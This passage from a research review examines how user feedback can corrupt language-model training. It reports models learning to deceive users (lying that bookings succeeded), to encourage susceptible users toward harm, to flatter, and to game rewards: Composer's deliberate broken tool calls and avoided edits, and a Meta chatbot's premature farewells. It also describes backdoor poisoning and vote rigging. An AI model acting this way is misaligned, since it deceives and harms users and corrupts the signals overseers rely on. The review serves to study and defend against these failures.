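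These were simple backdoors, and the attackers wrote the documents themselves, which users who only vote cannot do. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows.

### What a fixed number means for guarantees

Most of the theoretical guarantees depend on the clean fraction α or the contamination rate λ. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, λ was 0.0000016. At that rate, the best estimator of an average has an unavoidable error of only about 0.001 standard deviations. The experiment is consistent with this: the model's average behaviour barely changed, because the backdoor affects only prompts with the trigger, which contribute little to the average.

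The α that matters is therefore the clean fraction among the feedback on one topic. If an attacker casts m false votes on a topic that accounts for a share p of the n honest votes, the contamination rate on that topic is

m / (m + pn)

Among a million honest votes, 250 false votes on a single topic outnumber the honest ones there if the topic makes up less than one in 4,000 of the honest votes. The two-worlds argument then applies to that topic, even though 99.97% of all votes are honest. With a hundred million honest votes and the same 250 false ones, it applies only to topics rarer than one in 400,000.

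More users thus protect the subjects that people discuss, but they don't protect against a trigger phrase that only the attacker uses, because p stays at zero however large n becomes. More honest users also raise the overall α, which makes it easier to meet a guarantee's requirement that α be at least 0.99, even though the attack works as well as before.

The bandit results that limit the attacker's total corruption C measure the attack in a better unit, but they assume a few actions that all users help to rate. A developer of a language model needs either an honest majority or a trusted judgment on every topic that matters. Random audits usually miss rare topics, so checking each account's votes is more promising, because 250 votes from one account on an obscure topic are easy to spot. If the developer counts at most five votes per account on any topic, the attacker needs 50 accounts to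 have 250 votes counted.

### Manipulation without an attacker

Users can also teach a model harmful behaviour without meaning to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a company that keeps retraining its chatbot on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, played by other language models. KTO then trained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings. There were four settings:

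| Setting | What earns approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Support for what the user already wants to do | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Bookings | Good news, even if the booking tool has failed | Lie that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who takes the risk and enjoys it | Leave out the dangers |
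| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse extreme views, including violence |

When all the simulated users gave this kind of feedback, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on personal problems, making only a small minority of users susceptible to such encouragement. The model could read notes on each user's history, which described the susceptible users as gullible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else sound advice.

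Feedback from the other 98% of users could not offset feedback from the susceptible 2%, because the notes let the model respond differently to each group. None of the feedback from the susceptible users was clean. Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

The experimenters instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and the notes made susceptible users easy to identify. In follow-up tests where half of the users were susceptible, the model could also identify them from subtler differences in their first messages, though in some cases less accurately. The study shows what training can do if such users exist, but it did not measure how common they are. The GPT-4o update is evidence that a milder problem, flattery, can reach the public.

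### Safety data and a judge model

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in comparisons from two public safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, which corresponds to a user weight w of about 0.25, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased. This is likely because the safety data concerned other conversations, so the model could fit it and still do what the simulated users rewarded.

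The safety data did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Lower scores are better, and all the training here used the setting with personal problems:

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on user feedback | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
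| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A developer who relied on these tests would consider the last model the safest of the four, although it still encouraged simulated users to harm themselves. The tests also do not detect that the third model targets a minority of users.

The second defence used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the conversations before training and veto the harmful ones. Williams and colleagues tried giving this judge a plain instruction, giving it a written set of principles, and having it score harm from 1 to 5 with a cutoff of 2. They also tried a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

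Filtering the training data with a judge sometimes made the harm harder to detect. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the judge often failed to flag. In the settings with personal problems and politics, the judge removed much of the worst training data, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the judge had let through.

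This failure came from the judge's systematic errors, not from a shortage of judgments, since the judge checked every conversation. Each round of training favors the replies users like most among those the judge accepts, so any type of manipulation the judge misses tends to become more common.

The original model was almost harmless in three of the four settings. In every run that ended in manipulation, discarding the user feedback would have been safer than using it.

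### Robust training needs an anchor

Another approach is to change the training method so that bad preferences do less damage. Robust DPO, from 2024, assumes that each preference label is reversed at random with a known probability ε. Its loss is

[(1 − ε) × (loss on the label as given) − ε × (loss on the reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

The average of this expression over the random reversals equals the loss on the correct labels. Its denominator reaches zero at ε = ½, the same limit as in the two-worlds argument.

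This correction barely helped against one of the attacks by Fu and colleagues, which reversed preferences only on prompts with a trigger rather than at random. On a scale where higher means more damage, ordinary DPO scored 30.0 and Robust DPO 28.6. IPO, which limits overfitting, did best at 22.7, but it also let the attack change more of the model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

More recent methods estimate how reliable each annotator is, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes several. RE-PO estimates annotators' reliability and the correctness of their labels together, while RGPO infers a consensus and gives more weight to updates that agree with it. Both infer reliability from the annotators' own labels rather than from a trusted set. A 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues does use trusted data to choose among saved versions of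 a model, but its main setting assumes that no annotator is hostile.

Hosseini and colleagues' own method, TriTrust, learns a reward R and a trust value t for each rater at the same time. The predicted chance that rater k prefers option i to option j is

σ(t_k × (R_i − R_j))

Positive trust means following a rater's preferences, trust near zero means ignoring them, and negative trust means reversing them. Reversing the preferences of a rater who consistently lies makes their feedback useful.

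The difficulty is that changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same. In one solution the honest raters are right, and in the other the liars are. No amount of feedback can tell these apart. TriTrust starts with all rewards at zero and all raters equally trusted, so its first step follows the majority. In 200 simulations of each mix, it found the correct solution at these rates:

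| Raters | Correct solution |
|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% |

With ten raters, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, and it failed when adversarial raters were more numerous. Random raters had little effect, so reliable raters don't have to be a majority of all raters.

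A small trusted signal would remove this condition, because the two solutions disagree on every pair. If the correct one agrees with the overseer on 80% of pairs, 11 trusted comparisons would identify it about 99% of the time.

Under TriTrust, a rater who lies about only one topic would still earn positive trust. Ghasemi and Crowley's context-dependent scores address this problem. Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust on simulated robots, not on language models.

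### Refreshing a cheap reward model

A developer needs fewer trusted judgments if they are used to keep correcting a *proxy* reward model that is cheap to run. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* on two tasks without objectively right answers. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in alignment research. The trusted judgments came from an "expert", a stronger Claude model that critiqued and scored each story or plan. The proxy was based on the model being trained.

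Training on the expert's scores throughout took on the order of 100,000 judgments and set the standard for a perfect result. The table shows how much of the improvement each cheaper method achieved:

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy scores, no correction | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback used only to improve the task instructions | 0% | 25% |
| Proxy with better grading instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
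| Proxy retrained on expert critiques | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The second row is the closest to a trusted-only baseline, though it changes only the instructions, not the model. Combining the expert with a cheap grader did much better.

The method in the last row works as follows:

1. The expert judges answers from the starting model, and the proxy trains on these critiques.
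2. The model trains on the proxy's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert judges a fresh sample of the model's current answers.
4. The proxy trains on the new critiques, and the model's training continues.

In the cheapest version for stories, the expert made 3,000 judgments at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps.

An approximation by Ye and Benton helps to explain the need for fresh judgments. In a small training step, the expected expert score changes by about

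η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

where η is the step size and the proxy advantage is how far an answer's proxy score is above the average for that prompt. The average covers the answers the model gives now. Training therefore helps only while the proxy and the expert tend to agree about those answers. But training also makes the answers that the proxy overrates more common, so agreement falls.

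With an uncorrected proxy, the expert's scores rose at first, then declined within a few hundred steps. Old judgments are of limited help by then because they concern answers the model has stopped giving. Ye and Benton also found the decline difficult to reverse, so fresh judgments should arrive before the model has declined far. In the version with better grading instructions, they used 100 expert judgments every 50 steps just to check for a decline.

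The written critiques mattered a great deal, since a proxy trained only on the expert's scores pushed the model in the wrong direction within 200 steps of every refresh. In the tests on grading instructions, asking the expert to judge answers on which the proxy was uncertain, or disagreed with the expert, worked no better than picking answers at random.

The savings might be smaller with human experts, whose judgments are probably less uniform than one model's. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The proxy's mistakes were also not adversarial, whereas hostile users could change their behaviour after every refresh.

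### Learning from what users write next

A thumbs-down does not tell a model what was wrong with its answer, but the user's next message often does. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on such messages without ratings or a reward model. Their method computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) of the original answer would have been if the model had already seen the user's next message. The training signal for a token is

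log [ P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation) ]

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so they receive a negative signal and training makes them less common.

After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, mostly in mathematics and coding.

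Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, under idealised assumptions, this method maximises the reward of the user who wrote the message. That is the right goal for adapting a model to one person's taste, but a model that serves everyone will learn flattery from the users who enjoy it.

Real messages also mix corrections with personal wishes and new requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, developed SLIFT, which splits each message into parts and uses a frozen copy of the model to sort them:

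- A *Fix* is something every valid answer to the original request must satisfy, such as a factual correction. The model learns it as default behaviour.
- A *Spec* is an optional refinement, such as an analogy from cooking. A second component learns when a refinement of this kind is appropriate.
- A *Null* is unclear, irrelevant or a new request. The model does not learn from it.

Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of the parts in a set of real conversations as Fixes, 43% as Specs, and 38% as Nulls.

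On a benchmark with simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. Learning from whole messages with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues gave 49.6, and DPO on preference pairs built from the same conversations gave 47.8, below the original model's score. Selecting what to learn therefore accounted for nearly all of SLIFT's gain.

The gains from real conversations were smaller. With another model, Ministral3-14B, instruction following improved by 3.8 points, but the win rate over the logged answers rose by only 1.1 points on new requests from the same source as the training data. The quality of the feedback may partly explain this. An AI annotator found fully usable feedback in 97% of the tasks with simulated users but in only 50% of those with real users. Experiments with simulated users may exaggerate how much a developer can learn from real people.

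SLIFT uses the frozen model, instead of trusted labels, to check whether a correction is valid. This can protect against false claims that the model can detect, but not against an invented fact about an obscure subject. Li and colleagues compared SLIFT with the original model and with other ways of using the same conversations, but not with training on a small set of trusted judgments. They also did not test SLIFT with hostile users.

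### How far a small trusted set generalises

If trusted examples affected only the topics they cover, an overseer would have to judge every topic that an attacker might choose. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that a small set can reach much further than that. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model did something of this kind in 22% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues then trained it further on different sets of examples:

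| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on them achieved the same result as training on the large set of dilemmas similar to the test, with 28 times less data, and gave the best overall result in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. Training on examples close to the test mostly improved the test score, so it would have made the test less useful for detecting problems without making the model much safer.

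The quality of the answers mattered more than the quantity. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice set to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The model learned more from examples that explained the reasons for a choice than from examples that showed only the right choice, much as Ye and Benton's proxy learned more from written critiques than from scores. An overseer who can judge only a few answers may do better to explain each verdict carefully than to judge more answers without comment.

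Three million tokens is a small set for a language model, but it is far more text than a few hundred verdicts. Claude wrote the examples, so they are trustworthy only to the extent that Claude applied the constitution correctly. The tests also cover a limited range of situations.

For a developer who trains on user feedback, the main gap in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments is that no feedback rewarded behaviour that conflicted with the trusted training. In related experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, simulated users did reward harmful behaviour, and a large quantity of ordinary safety data was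 not enough to prevent it. Neither team tested whether a few carefully explained examples would work better when users reward harmful behaviour.

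## Records from deployed systems that learn from their users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. User approval had come into conflict with OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

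### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, and the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version,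 a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is less sure what caused the sycophancy than it is about what it released and which tests it ran. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift and that memory made it worse in some cases. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model leaving out one change at a time, and its post-mortem reports no such experiment.

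Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, they report that teams inside the company traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss it.

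Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the developer adds a user reward with a weight of 0.25, the primary reward's share of the total weight falls from 100% to 80%. OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so outsiders cannot tell how large the user weight w was.

The A/B test could not correct this mistake because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, all of which flattery can improve. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users given the new version were also more likely to return each day. The expert testers provided the only trusted evidence against the new version, and OpenAI gave it too little weight when deciding to release the model.

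The March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback was also biased. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer interested users an early trial. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two accounts, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

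### Meta's live test of three user weights

Meta's experiment with heart emoji is the nearest thing to a field measurement of w. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, then gave each version to randomly chosen users for at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts:

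| User weight (w) | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 9% | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 23% | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The first row is a trusted-only baseline, since experts' judgments supplied both of its rewards. Adding the user reward produced more hearts but lowered helpfulness and increased safety violations. Of the overseer's measures, only unnecessary refusals improved, falling slightly. The experiment therefore measures how much helpfulness and safety a developer gives up for more user approval, but the best w depends on how much the developer values a heart.

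Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages mean little, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. A gap of 0.07 implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 implies about 56%. Even these figures come from the helpfulness reward model used in training, not from new human judgments.

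The gain at the lower weight is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies, compared with 187 to 374 at the higher weight. One person may send many prompts, but both intervals assume that every prompt is independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

At the higher weight, the model began to exploit the reward by saying goodbye too early. People often attach a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the model answered each message with another farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The model had learned a habit that was merely correlated with sincere hearts, so this happened without an attacker or a dishonest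 user.

Hearts measure only a narrow kind of quality. They rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the model that predicted them was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

User feedback may be more useful for forecasting than for training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted heart score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to decide which versions to release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Those checks are essential, because a developer who used the same user signal to train a model and to approve its release would repeat the mistake in OpenAI's A/B test.

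Han and colleagues also propose rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is high, but they did not test this. Training would then use user feedback to choose among answers that the overseer's reward model already accepts. This would probably stop the pointless farewells, but it could still fail where the helpfulness model misses some kinds of bad answers, as the judge model did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

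### Coding assistants that retrain within hours

Programmers give a coding assistant feedback simply by working. Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

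0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

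To keep the feedback from going stale, Cursor releases a new version of Tab and collects data on it in 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a short period produces a lot of feedback.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. The reward comes from user behaviour, and Cursor uses its own tests to decide whether each new version is good enough to release. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the project rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but they are based on observed user behaviour.

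A pass-or-fail test before each release can miss a slow decline. Suppose each version is 0.1 points worse than the last at some skill, and the tests compare it only with that last version and detect only drops of a full point or more. With a release every five hours, the model could lose a point in about two days while passing every test. Also comparing each version with a much older one would reveal the decline.

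Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions on which Composer exploited gaps in the reward:

- Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file. The developers discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. They fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

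In both cases, the users' reactions were accurate, but the system recorded no feedback on the outcomes that caused the problems. Neither filtering out dishonest users nor taking a robust average would have helped.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with than a fixed benchmark does, because people who need working code will notice. That is plausible for a broken tool call, but less convincing for faults that appear months later, such as a security hole, because Composer gets its feedback within about an hour.

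Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's tests as the reward. Such tests make a trusted signal easy to produce, but the signal is still imperfect, and Cursor found that training on so many synthetic tasks also led to unexpected reward hacking.

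### Learning from the code that people keep

A rejected suggestion shows that something was wrong, while the code a programmer writes in its place shows what would have been right. Tencent trains its coding assistant CodeBuddy on this second kind of feedback. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe how the system turns ordinary editing into training examples:

1. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor.
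2. It watches the gap between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code.
3. It takes whatever is in the gap at that point as the right answer.
4. A language model cuts this down to the part that the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion.
5. Automated checks remove invalid code, passwords, malicious patterns and examples where it is unclear whether any suggestion was needed.

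Among Tencent's own programmers, acceptance of suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The starting model was trained only on conventional human data, so this is one of the few product reports with something close to a trusted-only baseline. Among outside users, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, and it increased in every programming language measured.

The gain in acceptance rate did not come only from making fewer suggestions, although Dong and colleagues trained their assistant to stay silent at times, which can raise the rate by itself. The share of all code that came from the assistant also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside Tencent. The monthly figures compare different periods, so changes in the product or its users may account for some of the difference.

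Selection seems to have mattered more than volume. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The main training set had 50,000 examples, equal to about 2% of one day's requests. In a separate test on Python code, however, performance improved as the set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

Code is a favourable case for learning from users because programmers have to live with the result, can run it to see whether it works, and must put effort into correcting it. Even so, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround rather than the best solution. A model trained on such code would learn the programmer's shortcuts as well as their knowledge.

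### Organised manipulation

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a better-known case but weaker evidence about learning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much it had learned from users. Ju and colleagues contrast Tay with Xiaoice, Microsoft's chatbot in China, as a sign that trolls behave differently in different settings. A developer therefore can't assume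 that two products will receive the same level of abuse.

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models solely by users' votes. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested attacks on the ranking in simulation. An attacker can raise a model's rank even by voting on pairs that don't include it, because the models' ratings depend on one another. A few hundred new votes, added to about 1.7 million past ones, were enough to improve a model's rank.

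The defences helped only partly. One detector looked for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Attackers who cast about 20% of their votes in line with the public ranking cut its accuracy to 20% and lost less than 15% of the favoured model's improvement in rank. Filtering out anomalous votes also weakened the attack, but in one test the favoured model still rose by more than six places. These results show that rigging is feasible, but they don't show that anyone has done it. Leaderboard votes also don't directly train a model.

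The known cases probably understate the problem. Google could count only the attempts it detected, and Tay's failure is known because it happened in public. An attack on an obscure subject, like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, could go unnoticed. A company that finds such an attack may also prefer not to publish the details.

### How much user feedback is reliable?

None of these companies reports a clean fraction α for its feedback. One of the few measurements from a public chatbot comes from the BlenderBot 3 data that Ju and colleagues examined. Crowdworkers judged about 13% of all messages rude or inappropriate and another 18% poor for other reasons, such as being nonsensical or off topic.

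The 13% does not measure the share of attackers, because people can be rude to a chatbot without trying to corrupt its training, and a careful attacker would be polite. The figures also cover conversation messages rather than ratings of the chatbot's answers.

Other measurements are closer to feedback but use stricter standards. In the data of Li and colleagues, about half of the real feedback was fully usable, and in the data of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, about half would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Together, these numbers would put α between 0.5 and 0.7, close to the point where the two-worlds argument rules out any guarantee, but they mix bad behaviour with vagueness and personal taste.

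A single α for a whole product is also misleading, because users are more reliable on some questions than on others. Programmers are usually right about whether code runs. But in the A/B test of GPT-4o, users on the whole preferred the version that OpenAI later withdrew for flattering them. The clean fraction on that question was probably below one half by OpenAI's later verdict, even if every user was sincere.

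So far, bias appears to have caused more of the known damage than attacks have. Neither OpenAI nor Meta attributed its problem to an attack, and ordinary preferences are enough to explain both. But bias is also easier to find, because it affects many conversations and shows up in averages, while an attacker can stay within one narrow topic. We therefore cannot determine from the published record what share of bad feedback comes from each.

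A developer could measure α for its own product with fairly little work. Having an overseer check 400 randomly chosen ratings would give the share that were correct to within about five percentage points. Repeating the check for separate subjects would show on which ones users can be trusted, although a random sample of that size would not find an attack on a rare topic.

### When users and the overseer disagree

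All of these estimates count a rating as wrong if it conflicts with the overseer's judgment, but the overseer can be wrong too. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

Even the GPT-4o case provides some evidence in favour of user feedback. People outside the company began complaining about the flattery as soon as the update came out, and within two days OpenAI had recognised a problem that its tests had not detected. Users supplied both the ratings that probably helped cause the problem and the complaints that exposed it. At Tencent, programmers' corrections improved the assistant beyond what conventional training data had achieved.

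Some disagreements are about taste, and neither side need be wrong. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognising signs of mental illness. Some users found it colder and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose among several personalities. When people want different things, such a choice works better than any value of w, because w can only set one compromise for everybody.

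The overseer may also have its own interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company under this pressure is not a neutral judge of whether its users want too much flattery. It also matters who within the company supplies the trusted signal, because in April its decision-makers had overruled expert testers who were right.

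The best evidence for the overseer comes from people who approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. In one example, Claude wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

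The most common type of severe case, potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened:

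| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three harms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a moral judgment that was not their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The signs of the last two harms often included expressions of regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" after sending a message written by Claude. People who had come to believe something false usually expressed no regret, presumably because they did not know it was false. User feedback can therefore reveal a harm only after the user has recognised it.

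This evidence has limits. An AI classifier decided which conversations were risky, sometimes wrongly. People who leave ratings may differ from other users. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also accept that the ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone else's judgment, which is not always harmful.

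The trusted signal did not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select the best one. This selection neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor substantially increased it. Even when an overseer's standards are better than users' instincts, a reward model will reflect them only if its training data cover the behaviour in question.

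Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the harm can be when a chatbot validates whatever it hears. It is unclear how many of the crises resulted from training on user feedback, because the people involved may already have been ill and the chatbot's behaviour had several causes.

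Some of the conflict between users and the overseer is between what people like at the time and what they think later. OpenAI plans to weight long-term satisfaction in response, but this is hard to measure. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta's chatbot in the second week, but caution that retention is much harder than hearts to predict from individual answers. People also came back more often with the flattering version of GPT-4o, so retention is not the same as benefit. Asking people again after they have acted on the advice would give a better signal, although it would also miss those who still believe something false.
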